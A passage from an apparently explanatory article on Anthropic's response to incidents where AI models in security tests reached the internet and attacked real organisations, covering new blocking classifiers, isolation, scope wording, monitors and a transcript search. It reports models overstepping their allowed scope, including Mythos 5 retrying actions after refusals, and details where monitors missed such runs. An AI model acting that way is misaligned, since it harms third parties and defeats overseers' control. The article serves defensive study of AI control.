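### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests, while it added other layers.

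Anthropic's main addition is a classifier that detects when a model probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskier internal security tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models attack that isolation to find weaknesses. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, a problem similar to the mismatch in ordinary companies.

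Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards had to commit to new practices before their tests resumed. Besides the escape trials, these include:

- By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model's own service. Partners verify this before every evaluation.
- The keys to that service stay outside the environment.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. Boundaries are instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims, such as "You do not have internet access".
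- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The rule about wording is easy to follow and useful, because an instruction still applies when somebody misconfigures the network. The shop's developer could write "Do not connect to server B" for the same reason.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. These requirements don't apply to customers who use the ordinary, safeguarded models, so a company with a coding agent would have to choose to adopt them.

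### Which measures have results?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tested several monitors on the transcripts of three of the four incidents. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was refused again.

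The 7% may be low partly because Anthropic had told the classifier not to block normal activities in a capture-the-flag exercise. If so, the classifier had the same wrong description of the environment as the agent.

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors catch the behaviour in these incidents "reliably", but gives no rate. It designed the monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

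| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Checking networks, credentials and identity before a run | Recommended; no measured result |
| Escape trials by the model | Required of Anthropic's partners; no published result |
| Stating limits as instructions | Large effects in Anthropic's reruns, though they faded as the session went on |
| Reviewing approved environments again | More than 10% of Anthropic's training environments had problems |
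| Expiry dates and reassessment after changes | Recommended; no measured effect on accidents |
| Continuous authorisation | Worked as designed in its author's own scenarios |
| Auto mode as a monitor | Would have refused 7% to 66% of actions, depending on the incident |
| New blocking monitors | Caught the known incidents; no rate published |

Most of the measures with quantitative evidence act during a run or review existing environments. Checks before a run have the least evidence, perhaps because a check that works leaves no incident to study. They are also among the easiest to do, and a team doesn't need a study to find out whether its staging agent can connect to production.

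### Why looking afterwards is not enough

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. On July 23, it began searching for models that had reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

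That search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. One of them contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

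This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests, because Anthropic does not report how often the method misses an incident. The method found all four known incidents, which shows with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 47% of similar ones. Even that assumes the four were a fair sample, and they may have been easier to find than average because the searchers already knew what they looked like.

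A company could not easily use the same method to find agents that had entered production from staging. Both systems may be on the same private network, with no public address to search for, and the commands may be identical. A search for the name of a production server would catch some cases. It would not find the reset of server A, because the transcript would show an agent following its instructions about which server to connect to and which tables to delete.
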